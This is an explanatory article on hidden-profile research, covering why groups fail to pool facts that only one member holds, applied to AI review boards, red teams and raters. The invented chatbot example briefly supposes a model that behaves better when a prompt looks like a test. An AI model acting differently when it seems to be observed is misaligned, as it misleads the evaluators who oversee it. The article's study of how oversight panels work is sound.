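# Why review panels overseeing AI outputs may miss what individual members know

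## What a hidden profile is, and which panels review AI outputs

A hidden profile is a group decision in which each member's own information favours a worse option, while the group's pooled information favours the best one. Psychologists have studied such decisions in the laboratory since 1985, mostly with small groups of students who choose among candidates for a job or an office. The groups usually pick the worse option, although their members together have all the information they need to avoid it. This matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI systems leave many safety judgements to groups. Some groups attack a model to find its faults, others advise on whether to release it, and large pools of workers score its answers. Organisers usually want the members of such a group to know different things, and a hidden profile can arise only when they do.

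In an invented example, four reviewers meet to decide whether their company should release a new chatbot. All four know the same three facts in its favour: it refuses the harmful requests in the standard test set, it makes fewer factual errors than the model it would replace, and customers in a trial liked it. Each reviewer also knows one fact against release that the others don't. One has seen it comply with harmful requests in Swahili. Another knows that the monitoring software loses track of long conversations. A third has read a complaint that the chatbot gave a customer somebody else's address, and the fourth has noticed that it behaves better when a prompt looks like a test. If every fact weighs the same, all four arrive ready to approve, because each knows three reasons for release and only one against, even though the group as a whole knows four against.

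The three favourable facts are shared information because every member holds them before the discussion starts. The four objections are unshared information because only one member holds each of them. A reviewer's leaning towards release before anyone has spoken is an initial preference. Pooling means bringing the separate facts into the discussion so that everyone can use them. A group may choose badly because it failed to pool its information or because the choice was hard. To tell these apart, experimenters also run a full-information condition, in which every member receives all the facts at the start.

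Sharing one or two objections is not enough to turn the four reviewers against release. If only the reviewer who knows about Swahili speaks up, she still counts three points to one for release, and her colleagues count three to two. If a second reviewer speaks, the two who have spoken count three to two for release and the two silent ones count a tie. Every reviewer counts a majority against release only once all four objections have been shared. In general, if each of *n* members holds one unshared objection and there are *s* shared points in favour, a hidden profile requires *s* to be larger than one and smaller than *n*, and the points to have roughly equal weight. If the leaked address were enough by itself to stop the release, a single mention of it could change the decision.

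Uneven knowledge does not always mislead a group. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which introduced the problem, compares two ways of distributing the same eleven facts among three members. Seven facts favor option A and four favor option B, and all three members know the four B facts. If the members also share four of the A facts and each holds a different one of the remaining three, everyone sees five to four for A. They prefer the right option, though less strongly than the full evidence supports. If they share only one A fact and each holds a different two of the remaining six, everyone sees four to three for B.

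### The 1985 experiment

To see what real groups would do, Stasser and Titus put 228 psychology students at Miami University in Ohio into groups of four. Each group acted as a political caucus choosing the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, such as his grades, hobbies and views on dormitory visiting hours, which a separate sample of people had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative items, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. A was the best candidate only in the sense that the evidence as a whole favoured him most. Stasser and Titus did not call him the correct answer, since choices of this kind often have none.

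In the full-information condition every member read all 48 items. In the other two conditions each member read ten items about each candidate, eight that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. Stasser and Titus distributed the items to make A look bad. They gave all four of his negative items to everyone but split his eight positive items among the members, so each student read two good things about A and four bad ones. In 21 groups they did the reverse for B, giving every member all four of his positive items and only one of his negative ones, which should produce an early consensus for B. In another 18 groups they tried to produce disagreement by giving two members nothing bad about B and the other two nothing bad about C.

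The students studied their descriptions, marked a private preference, handed the papers back and wrote down what they could remember. Then they went to another room and discussed the candidates from memory until they reached a decision. The experimenters had told them all that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others in the group might know things they did not. Afterwards the students marked a private preference again and repeated the memory test. The table gives the percentages that favoured each candidate.

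| Condition | Members before discussion | Members after discussion | Group decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information (18 groups) | A 67, B 17, C 17 | A 85, B 11, C 4 | A 83, B 11, C 6 |
| Unshared facts, consensus for B (21 groups) | A 25, B 61, C 14 | A 20, B 75, C 5 | A 24, B 71, C 5 |
| Unshared facts, split between B and C (17 groups that reached a decision) | A 21, B 46, C 33 | A 17, B 47, C 36 | A 12, B 53, C 35 |

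Fifteen of the 18 groups with full information chose A, compared with 7 of the 38 groups whose members had to piece together the case for him from what each remembered. In those 38 groups, support for A fell slightly after discussion, even though almost everything new that members could tell each other about him was good. Where members had started out leaning to B, B's support rose from 61 to 75 per cent.

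The split groups did no better than the others, although Stasser and Titus had expected them to, on the theory that people who disagree will examine more of the evidence. The seven groups that did choose A each happened to have at least two members who favoured him from the start. Early support mattered a great deal in all conditions. Of the 31 groups that began with three or four members behind the same candidate, 30 chose that candidate.

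The experiment's weak point is that Stasser and Titus measured what members remembered, not what they said. In the two conditions with unshared facts, members remembered more good points about the winner after the discussion than before, but not reliably more of the bad points their colleagues could have told them. This could mean that the unshared facts never came up, or that somebody mentioned them and nobody cared much. Much of the later research is an attempt to find out which happens.

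### How large the effect is

In a meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering 3,189 groups. They found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information.

They also separated two ways of measuring pooling. Information coverage is how much of the group's unshared information comes out, and discussion focus is the proportion of the discussion that consists of unshared information. A group can do well on one and badly on the other. If the four reviewers in the invented example spent their whole meeting on the Swahili problem, their focus would be perfect but their coverage poor, and they would still approve the release. If they went through all seven facts, their coverage would be complete but their focus only four in seven. Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that decision quality correlated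 .56 with coverage and .25 with focus, as reported in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). This suggests that getting each separate fact out once matters more in a meeting than cutting down the talk about familiar ones.

The effects varied with features of the task. Lu, Yuan and McLeod name the total amount of information, the proportion that is unshared, how strongly the distribution of facts pulls members towards the wrong option, and whether a member who sees the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. As Tausczik and Huang summarise the finding on group size in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, larger groups were more biased towards shared facts and made worse choices. Meeting by computer instead of face to face made no significant difference.

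The result on size needs some care because, in most of these experiments, only one person held each unshared fact, however large the group was. Adding members therefore added people who could mention the shared facts, but nobody else who could mention the unshared one. Tausczik and Huang ran online groups of 4 to 32 people and gave each rare fact to the same fraction of members whatever the group's size. Medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups brought out more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study of groups of three to six people, found no significant effect of size on how well they decided. A safety board of nine can still decide well, but it may have trouble if only one member knows about biology.

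In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch drew on a broader set of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people, and included working teams and tasks with no hidden profile. Across 43 estimates from 2,701 groups, the correlation between information sharing and performance was .37, or .42 after correcting for unreliable measurement, which tends to make correlations look smaller than they are. The corrected correlation was .50 (25 estimates, 1,490 groups) when sharing meant mentioning unshared facts, and .32 when it meant general openness, such as keeping colleagues up to date.

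A correlation of .50 means that differences in sharing are associated with a quarter of the variation in performance, which is a lot for one feature of a conversation. It doesn't prove that sharing caused the better performance, and the correlation varied with how performance was measured. For objective results, such as profits or the score in a computer simulation, the corrected correlation was .21, based on only eight estimates.

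Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams share more information when their members resemble one another (a correlation of .22) and when more members could have reached the right answer alone (.52, though from just four estimates). The teams with the most to gain from pooling information therefore shared the least, which should concern anyone who assembles a panel of specialists.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from groups that met once to work on an invented task. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) describe their study as the first hidden-profile experiment to use board members instead of students. The results suggested that the board members did not notice the bias in their own decisions.

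### Three kinds of panel

A red team is a group of people or models whose job is to find harmful or faulty behaviour in an AI system. Its members write prompts that might provoke such behaviour, record what the system does, and report the failures. In computer security, where red teaming is older, the team and the organisation that hires it first agree on the goals, the kind of attacker to imitate and what the report must contain. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams build on this practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for teams drawn from several parts of an organisation, and adds that the organisation need not fix every risk they find, which means somebody outside the team chooses among the findings.

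For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. They included company employees, outsourced testers, engineers and product managers, but only one domain expert, in risk and crisis management. More than half had less than a year's experience. *Organization Matters* also cites earlier research in which domain experts often collected data but had little part in design or decisions. The people who decide normally receive a written report with examples, which may leave out a tester's suspicion about an attack that partly worked.

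A safety review board is a standing group that advises or decides on whether an AI system may be trained further, used or released. Its members mostly judge from documents written by other people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a useful example because it publishes many such documents. The guidelines in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) call for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its public safety report on a new model, has separate chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and the model's ability to improve AI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that evaluate its models and safeguards from within the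 company. A board using such material has to combine the work of several specialist groups. It then issues a decision or a recommendation, and a recommendation may not be binding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group.

A rater is a person or model that scores or labels AI outputs. Typically a rater sees a prompt and one or more answers, applies written guidelines, and picks the better answer or marks a harmful one. Several raters may judge the same item without meeting, and the organiser then averages their scores or takes the majority label. Some projects also use adjudication, which means settling disagreements by discussion or by a further judge. The developers who train or test the model on these judgements usually receive a label or a number without the reasons behind it.

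Counting votes in this way cannot uncover a hidden profile. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one. Each votes guilty, and weighting the votes by confidence doesn't change the verdict. If they shared their evidence, they would find three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. Raters are in the same position if one of them recognises a slang term in an answer, another spots a chemical precursor, and each can submit only a score. If they all see the same text and have the same knowledge, nothing is hidden and a vote loses little.

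### What the explanations disagree about

Psychologists agree that groups do badly at hidden-profile tasks but disagree about how the facts get lost. One explanation is chance, since a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up and a fact that one person knows has only one. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment in which a language model helped run group discussions, describes both this effect and members' tendency to bring up whatever supports the option they already like.

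Another explanation is that the problem starts before anyone speaks. Members form preferences from the facts they have, then either bargain over those preferences or discount information that contradicts their own. This fits the common-knowledge effect, in which a fact sways a group more when more members knew it beforehand, because shared facts have already shaped several members' opinions by the time the meeting starts.

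People may also know they have something new to say and withhold it, because sharing it might put them at a disadvantage or because colleagues respond more warmly to familiar facts. Tausczik and Huang describe a related social process, in which people trust information more when others believe it too. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on social motives, which is that people fail to correct for repetition when they judge evidence, so one point made by three colleagues can feel like three points.

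These accounts can all be partly true, but they point to different solutions. If facts do not come up, then written notes, a set order of discussion or a list of who knows what should help. If members have already made up their minds, getting the facts out may not be enough, and the panel may need somebody who wants the other option. It is disputed whether someone assigned to object can replace someone who really disagrees. If members hold things back, much depends on who is listening and what members risk by speaking up, and a better form will not change either.

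People disagree about whether raters should talk to each other at all, because discussion lets them pass on mistakes as well as facts. A company that replaces some of its reviewers with AI models has to ask whether a panel of models, each with a different part of the evidence, does better than the students at Miami University did.

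## The view that discussion favours what everyone already knows

The simplest explanation for these failures is chance, which doesn't require members to be stubborn or afraid. Stasser and Titus proposed in 1985 that discussion works like sampling. Members rarely say everything they know, so a discussion includes only some of the group's information, and the facts known to the most members are the most likely to come up. Two years later, Stasser and Titus turned this idea into a probability model, which *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* (Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, 2005) describes along with later tests.

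### The arithmetic of who mentions what

Suppose that each member who holds a fact has the same probability *p* of remembering and mentioning it, whatever the others do. A shared fact stays out of the discussion only if all *n* members fail to mention it, so it comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An unshared fact comes up with probability *p*, since only one member holds it. In a group of four with *p* = 0.33, a shared fact comes up with probability 1 − 0.67⁴, or about 0.80, compared with 0.33 for an unshared fact.

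The four reviewers in the invented example share three facts in the chatbot's favour, and each holds a different objection. With these chances, even if no reviewer is biased or timid, an average meeting would bring out 2.4 of the three favourable facts and 1.3 of the four objections, and all four objections would come up in only about one meeting in 84. If each reviewer had a 90 per cent chance of voicing her objection, all four would still come up in just 66 per cent of meetings.

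In *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, Cruz (1994) writes the advantage of shared facts as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *p*. This is the chance that at least one of *n* members mentions a fact they all know, minus the chance *p* that a fact known to only one member is mentioned. The advantage is zero if nobody mentions anything or if everybody mentions everything. In a group of four, it peaks at about 47 percentage points, when *p* is roughly 0.37. Below that value of *p*, getting people to say more widens the gap, because the chance of hearing a shared fact rises faster than the chance of hearing an unshared one.

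| Unshared fact, any group size | Shared fact, 3 members | Shared fact, 4 members | Shared fact, 6 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 34 | 47 |
| 33 | 70 | 80 | 91 |
| 60 | 94 | 97 | over 99 |
| 90 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |

The formula treats all facts as equally memorable and all members as equally talkative. It also leaves out Stasser and Titus's other 1985 proposal, that people tend to bring up whatever supports the option they already prefer.

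### What groups mention, and when

Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989) examined what members of three- and six-person groups said in discussion, which the 1985 experiment had not done. Abele and colleagues report the result for groups of six that were told to discuss three options for 15 minutes before trying to decide. These groups mentioned 70 per cent of the facts that all members knew and 21 per cent of the facts that only one member knew.

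That is close to the 76 per cent of shared facts that the formula predicts a group of six will mention when *p* is 0.21. The small shortfall may mean that members' omissions are not independent, since a fact that one person finds dull will probably seem dull to the others too.

A group of three with the same *p* would mention only 51 per cent of its shared facts, so the gap should grow with the size of the group. Lu, Yuan and McLeod also found that larger groups were more biased towards shared facts. Cruz found that groups of four who shared only 38 per cent of their facts made more accurate decisions than groups of eight.

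The formula alone doesn't explain why a larger group would decide worse, because the chance that someone mentions an unshared fact stays at *p*. That chance falls only if the extra people take up time, leaving the one person who knows the fact fewer turns to speak. This happens on a safety board with a fixed agenda but may not in an email thread with no deadline.

*Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) reports that telling groups to collect the facts before anyone states a preference did not reduce the bias in the 1989 experiment or in two later ones, and may even have increased it. This may be because the instruction brings out more shared facts as well as more unshared ones. If it raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.30 in a group of six, the proportion of unshared facts that come up rises from 10 to 30 per cent, and the proportion of shared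 facts rises from 47 to 88 per cent. The gap widens from 37 to 58 percentage points, so the discussion looks more lopsided even though the group hears three times as many unshared facts.

Shared facts also tend to come up earlier in discussion. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), in *Information sharing in decision-making groups*, asked groups of three to choose which of three hypothetical candidates should teach an introductory psychology course. They gave some facts about each candidate to every member and divided the rest among the members at random. The groups discussed much more of their shared information than their unshared information, and groups without training discussed shared facts first and unshared ones later. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz (1998), in *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information*, also found that shared facts came up earlier.

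*Modeling the entry of shared and unshared information into group discussion* (Larson, 1997) reviews a version of the sampling model in which the chances change as people talk, and this version predicts this order. Greitemeyer and colleagues explain that people try not to repeat one another, so once they have mentioned the familiar facts, most of what remains is new. Suppose that at each turn one of the four reviewers, picked at random, mentions a random fact she knows that nobody has raised yet. The first fact has a three in four chance of being one they all know. If it is, the second has a two in three chance, and if that one is too, the third has a one in two chance. After three such facts, only objections are left. If the meeting stopped after three remarks, there would be a one in four chance that nobody had raised an objection.

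On this view, how much unshared information comes out depends heavily on when discussion ends. Larson and colleagues also found that facts came out more slowly when the task was more important, so a panel with an hour to decide something serious may run out of time before hearing what individual members know. Training in group decision making led groups to discuss more shared and unshared information, but the trained groups did not shift from shared to unshared facts as discussion continued.

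### A rival explanation from memory

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009) used the same formula to reach a different conclusion in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*. They argue that groups fail mainly because people forget and misremember, and because the structure of a hidden profile makes some mistakes impossible to correct. In their view, groups can fail even when nothing is wrong with how members share or weigh information.

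They first removed a possible objection to the 1985 experiment, that students might have had different tastes in politicians. Their candidates had 16 characteristics, such as age and military service, and the students saw only whether each was positive, neutral or negative. If the group chose a candidate, each student gained a dollar for every positive rating and lost 50 cents for every negative one. The students spent three minutes studying ten of the ratings for each candidate, wrote down what they remembered, and then discussed the candidates in groups of four for five minutes. Each group had a checklist with a line for every characteristic.

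The payments did make preferences more uniform. In the two elections meant to produce an early consensus for the wrong candidate, 43 of 48 private preferences were for him, a much larger share than in 1985. But the payments did not help groups choose correctly. Working from memory, 2 of 18 groups chose the best candidate, significantly worse than guessing. Both successes came in the opening election, so none of the 12 groups that faced versions of the 1985 distributions succeeded. When groups could bring their information sheets into the discussion, 12 of 12 chose correctly.

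To see how much the students would have needed to remember, Lightle and colleagues calculated what an ideal group would do. Its members remember each fact with the same probability *p*, make no mistakes, mention everything they remember, and choose the candidate who looks most valuable. In the consensus election, the best candidate, A, had eight unshared positive ratings and four negative ones that everyone saw. His rival, B, had four positive ratings that everyone saw and four unshared negative ones. Counting all the ratings, A was worth $6 and B $2.

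If *S* is the chance that at least one member remembers a shared fact, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, the group can expect to value A at 8*p* − 2*S* dollars and B at 4*S* − 2*p*. A looks better when

8*p* − 2*S* > 4*S* − 2*p*,

which simplifies to *p* > 0.6*S*. Since *S* is already about 0.97 at this level of recall, *p* has to be above roughly 0.58. Each member must remember about 18 of 30 ratings for the group to have a better than even chance. This is a necessary condition and not a sufficient one, because the group must also live up to all the other assumptions.

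The students remembered 33 per cent. At that rate, the same calculation gives A a value of about $1.05 and B a value of $2.54, so even a perfectly open and fair-minded group would usually have chosen B. The four reviewers would need even better memories. If they counted each point equally and relied only on points raised in the discussion, they would have to recall about 75 per cent, because their four objections barely outnumber the three points in favour.

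The experiment was small. Its 30 group decisions came from only 24 students, whom the experimenters reshuffled into new groups for each election. The elections with sheets also always came last, when the students had had more practice. Lightle and colleagues chose that order because seeing the sheets earlier might have alerted students that their own information was misleading. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since their other experiment ran five elections from memory and showed no steady gain.

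A more serious limit is that the groups could do the task by filling in a form and adding it up. The form listed every characteristic, the rating for each one they knew, and the price of every rating. A review panel has to decide for itself what to consider, and whether a leaked address outweighs a good test score.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Lightle and colleagues tested whether forgetting alone explained the groups' failures by giving students less to remember. In this version, 32 students considered candidates with only seven characteristics each, and each student saw four of the seven. The students now recalled 85 per cent of their ratings correctly. At that rate, an ideal group would find the best candidate 78 per cent of the time, but the real groups did so in 14 of 40 elections (35 per cent), about what guessing would produce.

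The groups did, however, share what they could remember and act on it. They filled in 60 per cent of the checklists completely, and 93 per cent of groups chose the candidate who came out best, or tied for best, on their own checklist. But students had misremembered 13 per cent of the ratings they had seen, for example by writing down a candidate's public service as positive when it was negative.

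In the chatbot example, a reviewer might wrongly recall that customers disliked the trial. Three colleagues know this is wrong and will correct her, which helps the case for release. If she wrongly recalls that the chatbot refused the harmful requests in Swahili, nobody can correct her, and the group loses an objection to release. The group can therefore make only the correction that favours release, the worse option.

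In the records, students made 141 mistakes about shared ratings, and the groups had corrected 124 of them by the time they filled in the checklist. In 21 of the 26 failures, the group might have chosen differently if someone could have corrected its wrong unshared information. Lightle and colleagues estimate that the success rate would have risen from 35 to 67 per cent if groups had corrected unshared mistakes at the same rate as shared ones.

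Other explanations were weaker. Some students had much worse memories than others, but allowing for this lowered the predicted success rate only from 78 to 77 per cent. Students were also worst at remembering bad points about the candidate they favoured. If they had remembered those points at the average rate and without mistakes, actual success would have risen to no more than about 40 per cent.

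This suggests another reason groups spend time on familiar facts. Two people who remember a shared fact differently need to work out who is right, which can't happen with a fact only one person has seen. Abele and colleagues point to earlier findings that groups also repeat shared facts more often and are more likely to include them in written summaries. The sampling formula covers only whether a fact comes up at all, not how often it is repeated. The need to check one another's memories could explain the repetition.

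It's less clear that the result carries over to richer material, because a bare rating is easier to mix up than a complaint about a leaked address. Lightle and colleagues reply that people may misjudge real descriptions even more often. They calculate that an error rate of 30 per cent would explain why a quarter of the students in one of the 1985 conditions preferred the best candidate before discussion, despite having mostly seen his bad points. But some of those students may just have liked him, and the calculation assumes that every such preference was an error, which Lightle and colleagues themselves call an extreme assumption.

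The checklist also makes it hard to rule out the sampling account. It listed every characteristic, so members could go through it and ask who knew about each one. In an ordinary discussion, which has no such list, a fact can go unmentioned because nobody asks about it. The experiment shows that groups can fail even when they share nearly everything they remember, but not that they would share that much without a checklist.

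### How much of the failure the bias explains

A meta-analysis of 45 independent effects from 20 publications confirmed that groups discuss more shared than unshared information, but the bias was smaller than expected. The bias was weaker when groups chose among few options, when they had less than 30 minutes, and when the task was a hidden profile rather than a choice between equally attractive options.

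The result for time is surprising if unshared facts come up late, because a longer meeting should give them a better chance of being mentioned. The result is consistent with the formula, since extra talk can bring out more unshared facts and still widen the gap, as it did in the calculation for groups of six. But the comparison is between different experiments, and those that allowed more time may have differed in other ways, such as having more material to discuss.

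The result for hidden profiles is stronger evidence against the idea that biased discussion explains bad decisions. Groups do very badly on these tasks, yet their discussions favour shared facts less than discussions of tasks with no hidden answer to discover. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, concluded that the obstacle seems to be too little pooling of information overall, not a bias towards shared facts. That fits the meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which the amount of unshared information that groups mentioned mattered more than the share of discussion they gave it.

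Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, reached a compatible result with groups of three that had to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. On this evidence, discussing shared facts does harm mainly when it leaves no time for unshared ones.

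Discussing unshared facts may not be enough for a group to choose well. Cruz describes an experiment by Boster, Hale and Mongeau (1990), who repeated part of the 1985 study with candidates for a university job and made the task more attractive to some groups. Of the groups in that condition that initially favoured a wrong candidate, 60 per cent chose the right one, while groups with the less attractive task did about as badly as those in 1985. Yet groups in both conditions were equally likely to discuss the unshared facts. Cruz notes that Boster and colleagues recorded only whether such facts came up, so the more successful groups may have discussed more of them or returned to them more often. If they didn't, something other than sampling caused the difference, such as how much weight members gave to what they heard.

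### Panels with the files in front of them

In most of these experiments, researchers took away participants' papers before the discussion. A safety review board can usually keep its papers, and if every member has read all of them carefully, there is no unshared information and neither account applies. The case is harder when the file is too long for any member to finish.

Abele and colleagues asked senior business executives on a leadership course to rank four candidates for president of a division of an invented company. Each executive could open any of the material on a computer, including interviews, personnel files and a search firm's report, but nobody had time to read it all, so some facts were read by everyone in a group and others by only one member. When the groups met a day later, they mentioned a fact more if more of their members had read it.

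However, a fact's general popularity among the executives predicted both how many members of a group had read it and whether the group discussed it, so the number of readers did not seem to be the reason it was discussed. This is likely because people open the documents they think are important and then talk about the same things. The number of readers in a group did predict whether the group repeated a fact, and repetition predicted whether the fact went into the group's written summary. Someone relying on that summary would be more likely to learn what several members had read than what only one had noticed.

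The sampling account predicts some improvement for a panel with complete files, because members who have the text in front of them need to remember less. But *p* also depends on whether members speak, and having the file open doesn't give them more time to do so. An objection that only one member has read would still be less likely to come up than a point they have all read, and the problem should get worse with longer files and shorter meetings.

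Lightle and colleagues' explanation predicts a larger improvement, at least when the file is small enough to go through line by line. Anyone who doubts a claim can look it up instead of relying on one person's memory. In support of this, Abele and colleagues cite an experiment by Parks and Cowlin (1996), in which groups were more likely to mention unshared facts when they could check the information during the discussion.

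Lightle and colleagues accept that managers normally bring their information to a meeting, but argue that bad memory in the laboratory stands in for people's limited ability to process and express what they know. They therefore don't claim that every panel with documents will do well. Their argument makes the findings more relevant to a real board, but it also weakens the prediction, because if a board with a complete file fails, they can say the file contained too much to process.

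The two accounts agree that it helps to have more than one person examine the same evidence. If two members have each read a page and each has a 33 per cent chance of mentioning an objection it contains, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 55 per cent, and either can correct the other. The accounts also agree that when the file is incomplete, the board has to rely on what individual members remember and say. If a tester nearly got a model to misbehave and never wrote it down, the board depends on that tester being in the room, remembering the attempt correctly and bringing it up.

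## The view that members make up their minds too early

Mentioning a fact may change nothing if listeners have already settled on an answer. Gigone and Hastie (1993), in *The Common Knowledge Effect*, asked groups of three to read short descriptions of students and judge their grades in a course. Each member first judged alone, and then the group agreed on a grade. Before the discussion, one, two or all three members had seen any given piece of information, or cue. Cues that all three had seen influenced the group's grade more than cues that only one had seen, a result known as the common-knowledge effect.

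### Influence without discussion

Because grades are numbers, researchers can use regression across many students to estimate a cue's influence. The cue's weight is how much the judged grade changes, on average, when that cue changes and the others stay the same.

Suppose that three group members each estimate a student's grade, and the group's estimate is the average of theirs. Each member who knows that the student attended every lecture raises her estimate by 0.3 of a grade point. Perfect attendance then adds 0.3 to the group's estimate if all three members know about it, 0.2 if two do and 0.1 if only one does. In general, if *k* of *n* members know a cue and each gives it a weight of *b*, its weight in the group's judgement is *kb*/*n*. In a group of three, a cue that everyone knows therefore gets three times the weight of a cue that only one member knows, even if the members discuss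 nothing.

Gigone and Hastie's results fit this view. Once they accounted for members' opinions before discussion, they found that the number of members who had known a cue had no further effect. If shared cues had mattered because people kept bringing them up, some effect should have remained. The groups' grades were also no more accurate than the average of their members' grades, so discussion seems to have added little. Members were unaware that shared cues had more influence, so asking a panel whether it considered all the evidence fairly probably wouldn't reveal the problem.

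Sampling bias is the tendency of groups to mention shared facts more often, while the common-knowledge effect is the greater influence of those facts on the decision. A group that read out every fact would have no sampling bias, but if its members then averaged the opinions they had arrived with, the shared facts would still count most.

Gigone and Hastie followed this up in 1997 with *The impact of information on small group choice*. Nicholson (2019), in *Moving the Frame Forward*, quotes their remark that members seemed to combine their opinions but "paid little attention to anything else". Averaging explains why a group ends up roughly where its members started, but not why somebody who hears three new objections would keep the same opinion.

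### Keeping a first choice after reading everything

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested people individually instead of in groups. Each participant read part of the information about some job candidates, then the transcript of an invented discussion in which the speakers shared every fact but reached no decision. When the information they read first was misleading, most participants still failed to pick the best candidate.

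Participants also rated how important and accurate each fact was, and how strongly it supported or counted against a candidate. They gave better ratings to facts that suited their first choice, and this bias statistically accounted for their tendency to stick with that choice. Psychologists call that tendency the individual preference effect.

Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, suggest that people examine a fact more closely when it conflicts with what they believe, and so find more wrong with it. This need not involve any wish to avoid the truth. A reviewer who favours releasing the chatbot might reasonably ask whether the customer who complained about the leaked address had made a mistake, or whether the address was public anyway. She is less likely to ask who chose the customers for the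 successful trial.

Another possible explanation for the 2003 result is that participants trusted the shared facts because other people vouched for them. Whenever a shared fact came up in the transcript, the other speakers confirmed that they had it too, and in the misleading condition most of these facts supported the participant's first choice. Faulmüller and colleagues separated the influence of confirmation from that of the first choice in an experiment with 90 students, who read about three applicants for a professorship. The full information favoured A, and the facts that the other speakers confirmed favoured B. Some students started with information that favoured B and others with information that favoured C.

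Of the students who first chose B, 58 per cent kept to B. The same proportion of those who first chose C kept to C, although the speakers' confirmations pointed to B. Only 23 per cent of them moved to A.

In their second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues replaced the transcript with plain lists of facts. Together, the 45 facts again favoured A, but each of three lists made B look best. Everyone in the first three rows of the table saw all the facts before making a final choice.

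| Procedure | Per cent choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read one list, chose, read the other two, chose again (16 people) | 25 |
| Read all three lists at once, then chose (18 people) | 78 |
| Read one complete list, then chose (15 people) | 87 |
| Read one list each, chose, then discussed in threes (15 groups) | 7 |
| Read one complete list each, chose, then discussed in threes (5 groups) | 100 |

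The drop from 78 to 25 per cent is the clearest evidence for the effect. Repetition can't explain it, because people in both conditions saw the shared facts three times. The wording of the lists may have contributed a little. The experimenters called the first list "your information" only when they asked for an early choice, and people tend to value information more when they regard it as their own.

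### How much of the groups' failure this explains

Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25 per cent figure to estimate how groups of three would do if they exchanged every fact perfectly and suffered only from their members' early preferences. If such groups went with the majority, at least two members would have to find the right answer, which would happen in

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16 per cent

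of groups. That is not significantly different from the 7 per cent of real groups that succeeded. If one member with the right answer could always persuade the other two, the success rate would be 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. On the first assumption, early preferences explain nearly all of the failure. On the second, they would still defeat about four groups in ten, but something else must have gone wrong in most of the real groups.

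These estimates are rough because the 25 per cent figure comes from only 16 people. The true figure could plausibly lie between 7 and 52 per cent, which would give a success rate between 20 and 89 per cent in the second calculation.

A later replication at the University of Kent succeeded only in part. Nicholson recruited 120 adults online and asked them to choose a president for a new university campus. With one complete list, 84 per cent chose the best candidate, much as in the original experiment. Only 32 per cent did so when they read four separate lists at once without making an early choice, compared with 24 per cent of those who made an early choice after the first list. The difference between 32 and 24 per cent was not significant. Most of the drop from 84 per cent seems to have come from having to combine four lists, on which each shared fact appeared four times and each unshared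 fact once.

Nicholson found that 76 per cent of people who made an early choice ended up with the misleading candidate, compared with 54 per cent of those who did not. However, she had left out eight people whose early choice was a different candidate. She could not remove similar people from the comparison group, because nobody there had made an early choice. With those eight included, the figures are 67 and 54 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

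In *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura (2021) combined nine of their own online studies and found that women were more likely than men to correct a misleading first choice. Women's odds of doing so were about 1.8 times men's (an odds ratio of 0.56 for men relative to women). Men and women did equally well when they started with one complete list. All nine studies used the same three candidates, so it would be rash to choose panel members by gender.

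The Kent result suggests that some of what looks like stubbornness is difficulty putting scattered facts together. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* (Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2009) supports this. People working alone on a hidden profile were more likely to identify the best and worst options if they listed and organised all the information about each one. Sorting the facts further, by whether they were favourable or new, made no difference.

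### Learning what the others prefer

Members of real groups usually share their first choices. Jarrett (2010) reports in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* that, according to the psychologist Andreas Mojzisch, 90 per cent of discussions open with an exchange of preferences. Most of the student groups that Nicholson observed at Kent also began this way, often with somebody asking the others whom they had chosen.

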